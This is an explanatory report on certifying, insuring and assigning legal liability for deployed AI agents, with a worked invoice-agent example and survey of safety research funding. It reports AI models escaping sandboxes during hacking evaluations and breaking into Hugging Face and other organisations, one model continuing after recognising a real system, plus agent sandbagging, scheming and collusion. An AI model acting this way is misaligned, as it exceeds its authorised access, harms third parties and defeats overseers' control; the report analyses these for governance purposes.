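| World Economic Forum profile | Seven sections, on scope, context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-off | The company's own managers and risk staff | An internal record that authorises one deployment |
| Singapore Consensus principles | Ten properties, with examples of good practice | Nobody in particular | Guidance |
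| AIUC-1 | More than 50 controls in six areas, plus adversarial tests | AIUC and an auditor | A certificate for the agents in scope |

The World Economic Forum profile comes closest to an assurance argument. For the invoice agent, the section on authority would permit payments of up to $500, require approval for larger ones and prohibit adding suppliers. The section on controls would be complete only when the agent couldn't bypass these limits in normal operation and staff had tested how to pause it, revoke its access and shut it down. The test evidence must refer to a specific version and configuration, and no critical limit may depend entirely on another AI system. The deployment's owner and the person accountable for the risk then sign.

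This gives the company a precise claim and the names of the people who accepted it. But a supplier or a bank has little reason to believe the claim, because the company assessed its own work. A manager who is in a hurry to deploy the agent may also accept weak evidence.

The ten principles help a company find gaps in its argument. Validated deployment covers testing before use, while runtime assurance covers whether an agent still behaves as it did when someone approved it, since its memory and surroundings change. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and set no pass mark. Some principles are also much more mature than others. Least privilege is widely accepted and has working tools, but multi-agent stability, which concerns failures that arise when agents interact, is still largely a research topic. The controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning.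 The companion report excludes agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goals, so an agent that quietly held back effort could fall outside its scope.

AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that produces a certificate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes a process of four to eight weeks for most organisations:

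1. AIUC looks for gaps in the agent's policies, documents and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the customer to close them.
3. AIUC tests the agent against hostile scenarios, including prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC-1 applies to a particular deployment, while the international standard ISO 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI in general, so an AIUC-1 certificate is more useful to someone choosing an invoice agent. For payment tools, AIUC lists separate controls for which tools an agent may use, transaction limits, tool-call records and independent attempts to make the agent exceed its authority.

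The main doubts about AIUC-1 concern independence. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor decides which agent to submit and chooses the auditor. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. By Schellman's own description, AIUC also helps customers fix the problems it later tests for, which adds to the concern.

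AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since their insurance business would bear losses on certified agents. This is a reasonable point, and credit rating agencies had no such stake. The strength of the incentive depends on how much cover AIUC itself pays for and whether customers make claims. A firm that certifies many agents but insures few would earn its fees with little at risk.

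A certificate for the vendor's agent would also probably not cover the weakest premise in the invoice argument. The company that uses the agent owns the supplier file and employs the staff who are meant to phone before changing it. An auditor could correctly certify that the agent pays only accounts on file even if a fraudster's account were in the file. The company could cover the file and the phone checks in its World Economic Forum profile, but only if somebody thought to ask about them.

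### Does every model update cancel a certificate?

A common objection to certification is that agents change too quickly. New models arrive every few months, as Anthropic's did in 2026. If a certificate describes the agent that the auditor tested, it no longer describes the agent in use once the model is replaced.

The objection is strong because a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor didn't, and a customer couldn't foresee those failures from the older model's test results, however thorough. Similarly, according to NIST work cited by Bengio and colleagues, security defences that hold against the attacks in a test can still fail against new attacks aimed at a system's new abilities. A quick repeat of the old tests could also miss the most dangerous change, which may be one that nobody was testing for.

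Still, much of the invoice argument would hold after an update, because a new model doesn't change the bank's $500 limit, the supplier file or the Friday comparison. But the 1,000 correct payments came from the old version, so they no longer support the claim that the agent seldom pays the wrong amount. The company could run 1,000 past invoices through the new model and, since it already knows the right answers, have a program check the results overnight. For an agent that writes research reports, the same check might take people weeks.

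The company should also retest whether the agent has another route to the bank. The payment software hasn't changed, but a more capable model might find a forgotten access key that the old one never looked for. AIUC recommends this kind of targeted reassessment, in which a firm identifies the risks, controls and tests that a change affects. It says a full reassessment is unnecessary if the firm can show that the rest are unaffected. When the change is a new model, the firm can't show this just by pointing out that the other software is the same.

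Besides model updates, AIUC's list of changes that matter includes new instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and countries, as well as new threats. If the company starts paying foreign suppliers, its old evidence may no longer apply even though the agent is the same. The objection is therefore too narrow, because a certificate can go out of date without a model update. It is also too broad, since much of the work behind a certificate may still hold after an update.

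Certification schemes handle this by setting expiry dates and repeating some tests. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a certified customer service agent, reports that the certificate is valid for 12 months if testing is repeated at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists quarterly third-party tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs among the requirements. UL's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), from a long-established product testing company, makes its AI safety certificate valid for three years. Three years could suit a fixed safeguard but is hard to justify for evidence about how a particular model behaves.

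Quarterly tests are much better than annual ones, but a model update that arrives at a random point in the quarter would still go untested for about six weeks on average. The invoice agent would handle some 2,500 invoices in that time. If the provider allows it, the company can avoid this by staying on the old version until someone has tested the new one. But waiting also delays any improvements in the update. A customer who had put off the changes Anthropic made after the Apollo test would have kept a classifier that missed 12% of the attacks instead of 7%.

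A certificate doesn't justify going a year without checks, as the objection holds, but the objection is weaker against the tests behind the certificate, because the company can repeat them. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the vendor can't name the model version it tested, the company should run its own invoices through the agent before letting the agent pay any.

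## Accountability: who answers for an agent's actions

Evidence that an agent is reliable doesn't settle who pays when it makes a costly mistake. Suppose a company runs the invoice agent without the sample policy and, to save trouble, gives it credentials that also let it change supplier records. A forger copies the paper supplier's $4,180 invoice, changes the account number and sends it a day before the real one arrives. The agent updates the record and pays the forger, and the supplier still wants its $4,180.

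A party can be responsible for a loss in four senses. It caused the loss if the loss would not have happened without something it did. It is to blame if it did wrong, deliberately or through carelessness. It is legally liable if the law makes it pay compensation or a penalty, and it is accountable if it owes somebody an explanation. A party can be responsible in one sense but not the others. For example, an employer is usually liable for an employee's careless mistake at work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

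| Party | Cause | Blame | Legal liability | Giving an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built an agent that a false invoice could deceive | Little, unless it hid a known weakness or exaggerated what the agent could do | Mostly whatever its contract with the company says, often up to a cap | Owes the company its test results if the contract requires them |
| Deployer (the company) | Let the agent change account numbers | A good deal, because one phone call to the supplier would have exposed the fraud | Probably still owes the supplier $4,180 | Has to explain the loss to the supplier, its auditors and its insurer |
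| User (the clerk) | Started the payment run | None, unless the clerk ignored a warning | Unlikely, since the employer normally pays | Has to tell the company what the instruction was |
| Forger | Wrote the false invoice | Most of it | Owes the money back and has committed a crime | Would have to answer in court if the police made an arrest |

The agent also helped cause the loss, but it has no money and no legal standing, so holding it responsible would compensate nobody. Accountability means that an identified party must explain an agent's actions and bear the consequences. Here that party is mainly the company, although the forger is more to blame.

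The supplier might have to share the loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a US case that did not involve AI, one car dealer owed another more than $700,000 and wired the money to a hacker who had broken into the seller's e-mail. The appeals court sent the case back to determine whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the loss. If the forger got the invoice from the paper supplier's badly protected mailbox, the company could similarly argue that the supplier's carelessness contributed.

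### The accountability gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns can act in ways for which it would be unfair to blame its maker or its operator. Applied to AI agents, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody intended the agent's harmful act.
2. Nobody could have foreseen it.
3. Nobody controlled the agent when it acted.
4. People answer for an act only if they intended it, could have foreseen it or controlled it.
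5. So nobody answers for it.

The first premise holds for many failures, such as when an agent misreads a figure and pays ten times too much, but not for the forged invoice, because the forger intended the payment.

The second premise is plausible only if foreseeing an act means predicting it in detail. Blycha and colleagues point out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case in which Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole and a boy knocked one in. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion that followed, but the House of Lords still allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that the agent would pay this particular invoice, but any company that automates its payments can foresee that someone will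 send it a false one.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer ought to know agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions, because the press has reported many such cases. They therefore consider an agent's unpredictability part of the foreseeable risk. They apply this even to agents that staff use without permission, because directors have a duty to keep themselves informed.

Foreseeable harm isn't enough for negligence, because a court also asks whether the company took reasonable care. A classic US test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), treats it as negligent to omit a precaution when

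*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose 60 suppliers a year change their account numbers and a call to check each one takes ten minutes. At $40 an hour, the calls cost $400 a year. If the company would otherwise lose $4,180 to a forger about once every five years, the expected loss is 0.2 × $4,180 = $836 a year. Skipping the calls would be negligent under this test. Courts seldom have such tidy numbers, but they weigh the same things.

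The third premise leaves out decisions that people made before the agent acted. Nobody was supervising the agent when it paid the forger, but someone at the company had chosen its credentials and decided that nobody needed to approve the payment. Similarly, few people would excuse a driver who parked on a hill without the handbrake just because the driver wasn't controlling the car when it rolled away.

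Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on the fourth, which is reasonable for blame but wrong for legal liability. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even when they took care.

If everyone took reasonable care and an agent still did harm, there may be nobody to blame, although the law can still decide who pays. Many crimes also require intent. In July 2026, AI agents committed a break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, who expects that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have counted as a crime under the main US hacking law and led to an indictment or sanctions. If no person meant to break in, that charge is much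 harder to bring. Even a party that is clearly liable in principle may be impossible to identify or too poor to pay.

### What the courts have decided

Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Without one, a country still has its general law of contract, negligence and product liability, which courts have begun to apply to agents.

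The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

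The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the reasoning also fits agents that take actions. The airline had chosen to answer customers with software, and customers had no reason to trust one part of its website less than another.

Vendors of AI software face legal risk too, not only the companies that deploy it. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied the screening software, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. The judge did not decide whether any discrimination took place. If the theory holds, a vendor whose software makes decisions for its customers could be directly liable to the people those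 decisions affect.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person" and treated the user as the one who had accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling concerned access, not compensation, but together with *Moffatt* it suggests that courts will attribute an agent's actions to a person or a firm rather than to the software, though they may disagree about which person or firm.

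Contract law has dealt with similar software for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. A company therefore can't escape a purchase just because its software made it without human involvement.

Product law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to go ahead, and the parties later settled without a trial. Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, described in PPC Land (2026), pleads negligence, strict liability (where the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness) and public nuisance. The suit concerns a chatbot's conversations, and no court has yet decided whether strict liability applies.

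The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would not help the company that paid the forger, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses. US product law also generally limits a business that has lost only money to the remedies under its contract. A company should therefore read the liability cap in the vendor's terms before it buys an agent.

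### Two companies' agents break into other firms

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models began looking for answers to the test on other companies' systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

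Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later and disclosed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI calls the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is close to the first premise of the gap argument. OpenAI's timeline makes the second premise hard to defend. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. When a related outage led to a security response on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, so poor communication between teams may explain the failure without excusing it.

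OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

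Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known they had a claim against anyone.

Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says it is "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic thereby accepts the work of preventing a repeat, but it does not admit legal liability, and its statement doesn't settle how much Irregular should pay if one of the three organisations sues.

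Both companies have given public accounts. OpenAI also published a technical report and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The remaining dispute is over what the companies owe the authorities. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported in August that fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion. California sued on 16 November.

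*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the whole community. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Incidents at other companies give this reply some support. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model also accessed three companies' systems during a test, and Axios adds that Meta disclosed a similar case.

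California's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show why a company's own report can't replace answering to someone with the power to demand what the report leaves out.

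These disclosures will make it harder for anyone to claim surprise. In advice to companies that use agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that "the risk is no longer hypothetical".

### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can restrict or recall a model, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

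OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't escape from. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission officially confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

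The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to what they were doing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation concerned with placing things on the market, so it doesn't easily apply to a model that its developer never released. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company had planned to test anything on a stranger's servers.

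The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models that companies use only internally. The dates of the tests could also matter, because an exemption for work before release is harder to claim for a model already on sale. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which both took part in break-ins, became commercial products.

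The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a developer has to assess a dangerous model before release, and a rule that left out this assessment would not cover the riskiest stage. But a court would also have to give the exemption some meaning, and could find that Parliament chose to exempt research. According to Gori, experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing.

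Reporting duties are also uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. But according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

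Even a successful EU case would end in a fine or an order to change something. Neither would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

### What American law requires, and of whom

Three US states have passed laws regulating the developers of the largest AI models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the New York and California rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers those in Illinois.

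| State | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

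According to KQED, California's incident-reporting law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under that law to report the Hugging Face break-in. Reports under the law also go to a state emergency office, not to the public. Yet California has long required companies to disclose when someone steals personal data from them. A company that an agent breaks into may therefore have to disclose the break-in even when the company that ran the agent does not.

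California's law also bars developers from making misleading statements about their compliance. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and such ambiguity weakens a developer's duty to follow a framework it wrote itself.

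All three laws are mainly about giving an account, and none sets up a scheme to compensate people whom an agent harms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that a proposal in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A victim like Hugging Face would then have a clearer claim. As of early December, the proposal was a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

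Little of this covers deployers. The company with the invoice agent trains no large models, so the state laws don't apply to it. The SAFE AI Act would let an outsider sue the developer, but if the company's choice of credentials caused most of the harm, someone would still have to divide liability between the two. It is also unsettled whether a deployer should be strictly liable.

Strict liability would spare outsiders from having to prove what went wrong inside software they can't inspect, and it would give the deployer, which profits from the agent, a reason to restrict it. But Blycha and colleagues warn that the scale of this liability will deter companies from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure it. A sensible compromise would be to make the deployer strictly liable to outsiders for actions it gave the agent the power to take, and let it recover part of the cost from a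 developer whose product was defective. The deployer could then reduce its liability by limiting what the agent can do.

### When several firms' agents are involved

Assigning responsibility gets harder when an agent deals with other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who can act when something fails. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, but none can control the whole system. In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties on public infrastructure, with no central authority.

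When the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read an attachment, the company governs both. If the sub-agent misreads an amount, the company is accountable to all outside parties for the wrong payment. The company may then have a claim against the vendor.

The federated case is more like a chain of subcontractors. Suppose the paper goes straight to a branch office that keeps no delivery records. The invoice agent asks the supplier's agent for proof of delivery, and the supplier's agent asks the freight firm's agent, which returns a note for the wrong order. So the company pays $4,180 for paper that never arrived. It can demand a refund from the supplier, which can then pursue the freight firm, and neither claim requires anyone to decide which agent was at fault.

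This fails if one firm goes bankrupt or its logs don't show what its agent sent. It can also fail when every agent works as intended. The supplier's agent might treat a question about a delivery as a sign that the goods had arrived, and the invoice agent might treat the reply as proof. Each company could show that its own agent had followed its rules. Reid and colleagues warn that such failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

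The firms can reduce the problem by assigning roles before the agents start work. For the paper deliveries, they might agree on the following:

| Role | Who takes it | What that party accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the payment | A named manager at the company | Explains any wrong payment, and can stop the agent |
| Source of the delivery record | The freight firm | Bears the loss if its agent confirms a delivery that didn't happen |
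| Counterparty to the company | The supplier | Refunds the company within 30 days, then recovers the money from the freight firm |
| Keeper of the evidence | Each firm for its own agent | Hands over the relevant log entries within five days |
| Unexplained failures | The company and the supplier | Split the loss equally if nobody can find the cause |

The last row matters most because without it the firms could spend more than $4,180 arguing. An equal split is somewhat arbitrary, but it is cheap and gives both firms a reason to keep good records. Many legal systems have a rougher solution for people outside the contract. When several parties cause the same injury, the victim can recover the whole amount from any one of them, and that party is left to collect from the others.

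In an open environment, the company may have no contract with the other party and may not know who it is. A reliable agent identifier would help the company find someone to sue, but would not ensure that they could pay damages. Where no existing party can control a risk, Reid and colleagues aim to describe the gap to policymakers. Until someone fills that gap, the company can limit its agent to counterparties that have signed an agreement.

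Competition law could have a gap when agents collude. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that different firms' agents might cooperate to reach a goal by unlawful means, such as price-fixing. The law generally prohibits agreements between rivals but allows them to charge the same price if each sets it independently. If two agents settled on a price in messages that no employee read, a court would have to decide whether the firms had agreed to anything. A negligence standard would be easier to apply here than a test of what the firms intended.

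### Who will insure an agent

Insurance can pay for a loss that the responsible company couldn't afford. AIUC, whose certification scheme is described above, sells cover linked to its certificates. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Armilla, a start-up, had begun selling cover for AI errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London.

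Buyers should check what triggers a payment. Armilla's policy, as the newspaper described it, pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. In the company's example, a chatbot that used to be right 95% of the time falls to 85%. The policy might not cover the forged invoice, because an agent can make one expensive mistake without any drop in its average performance.

Ordinary business insurance may not cover the loss either. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors, which would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. Insurance against payment fraud often requires that a criminal deceived an employee, so an insurer could argue that it doesn't apply when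 the criminal deceived only an agent. A company should ask for wording that includes its agents before it lets them make payments.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Car accidents are mostly independent of one another, so an insurer with many customers can predict its yearly costs. But thousands of invoice agents may run on the same model, and a forger who finds a trick that fools one could use it on all of them in a week. If 10,000 customers each lost $4,180, their insurer would owe nearly $42 million at once.

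Premiums can also push a company towards safer arrangements. In the earlier example, a 1 in 100,000 chance per invoice of losing $2 million gave an expected loss of $400,000 a year. An insurer that understood this risk would charge more than that, so the company would do better to have the bank cap the agent's payments at $500 and insure the remaining risk. The insurer would then want proof that the cap works and that staff phone suppliers about new account numbers. If the company let those checks lapse, the insurer could refuse its claim and leave it to bear the loss.

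## Attention: how much work goes to deployed agents and to long-term AGI risk

Courts, insurers and auditors are dealing with AI agents already in use. Much of the public debate about AI safety is about the fear that people will permanently lose control of AI far more capable than today's. Critics say this fear takes attention away from the problems of current AI. Testing that claim requires measuring attention, and the available measures are the number of papers, funding, staff, laws and how worried people say they are.

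These measures can give different results. A company that tightens its invoice agent's permissions is working on a deployment problem but publishes no paper about it. A foundation can double its spending on alignment research in a year, but the resulting papers take another year or two to appear.

Anyone counting this work also has to define "deployment problems" and "long-term concerns", and a lot of work fits both categories. Software that searches an invoice agent's log for suspicious payments uses much the same methods as software meant to catch a future AI working against its developers. One grant to Apollo Research could be counted in either category. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that an industry-backed fund has paid Apollo to build monitors that look for scheming in AI agents, meaning the hidden pursuit of goals their developers don't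 share.

### What researchers publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by people at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025. About half had words such as "safety", "bias" or "testing" in their titles or abstracts. An OpenAI model classified 1,178 of those as actually being about safety or reliability, and a model then assigned each of the 1,178 to one of eight categories.

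The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which happens before a model is released. To find work on high-stakes uses and risks after release, Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for terms such as "clinician", "finance", "phishing" and "hallucinations". Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers. Only about 16% of those papers concerned safety or reliability, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% of corporate safety research ignores deployment. The search was crude. Only 18% of the papers that matched the finance terms were safety papers, while a paper on restricting an agent's credentials would probably have matched none of the search terms. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what its developers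 wanted, is both a search term for deployment risks and part of the definition of pre-deployment alignment.

Strauss and colleagues describe research on agent safety, one of the eight categories, as "notably absent" from the companies' output. But their data end just as the deployment of agents began to rise steeply.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI papers containing forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 candidates and sorted the 383 that passed into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes classifiers that fail because of badly labelled data. The least common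 was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

The review concludes that the usual division between near-term and long-term problems oversimplifies the field, because the same technical questions come up in both. That seems right, but the review's method made the field likely to look broad. A search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noisy data, and the review left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss existential risk at length. A broad field also doesn't necessarily pay much attention to deployed agents. Many of the agents in these papers learn by trial and error in simulations and have little in common with one that reads e-mails and pays invoices.

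A newer count runs to the end of 2025. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers, on matters such as discrimination and privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. Over the six years there were 2,182 safety papers, on topics that included these:

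| Topic | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks | 28 | 1.3% |
| Safety of several agents working together | 19 | 0.9% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |

These conferences therefore publish very little on catastrophic scenarios or on supervising agents. Most of the papers study models in isolation, and only 0.8% of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Silva was investigating whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found that none of the 2,182 papers named them. The study had no category for a single agent's permissions or approvals, so some research on agents is probably counted under red-teaming.

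The totals depend heavily on how safety is defined, which Silva calls a design choice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition than Silva's, one that includes robustness and explainability, and found nearly equal numbers of papers purely on safety (2,874) and purely on ethics (2,959). With the narrower definition, Silva found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over much the same period.

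The count for monitoring varies even more. "Lack of monitoring" is the second most common type of risk in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, because they include explainable AI and privacy violations in that category. Silva counts interpretability separately, which leaves monitoring with 18 papers.

Research on agents has clearly grown since March 2025. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) draws on 683 papers, 577 of them from 2023 or later. Both collected work related to agents, so they can't show what share of all safety research it makes up. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published the studies of autonomy and approval described earlier, so at least those two companies are no longer "notably absent".

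### Where the money goes

Donors have rapidly increased their spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) attributes this urgency mainly to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

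Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Both totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money appears twice when one funder gives through another. A single funder's total also depends on what it includes. Manifund adds up two of Coefficient Giving's funds to get $409 million in grants for 2025, which is $58 million more than Coefficient Giving's own figure.

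Staff numbers have not kept up with funding. Together, the 13 funders have about 140 people working on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, has publicly named three people on the team responsible. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve.

Donors who focus on AI's present effects have promised less. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have committed $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, employment and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. Other donors also fund such work, though, and agents are only a small part of what this coalition funds.

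Government budgets are smaller and harder to divide between present agents and future AGI. For the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST, the US standards institute, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists both the secure deployment of American AI and tracking competition with China among CAISI's areas of focus.

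One British programme on agents that act for people has more funding than another on AI alignment. *Scaling Trust*, from the government research agency ARIA, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of over £27 million, according to Manifund, and its backers include AI companies and private donors.

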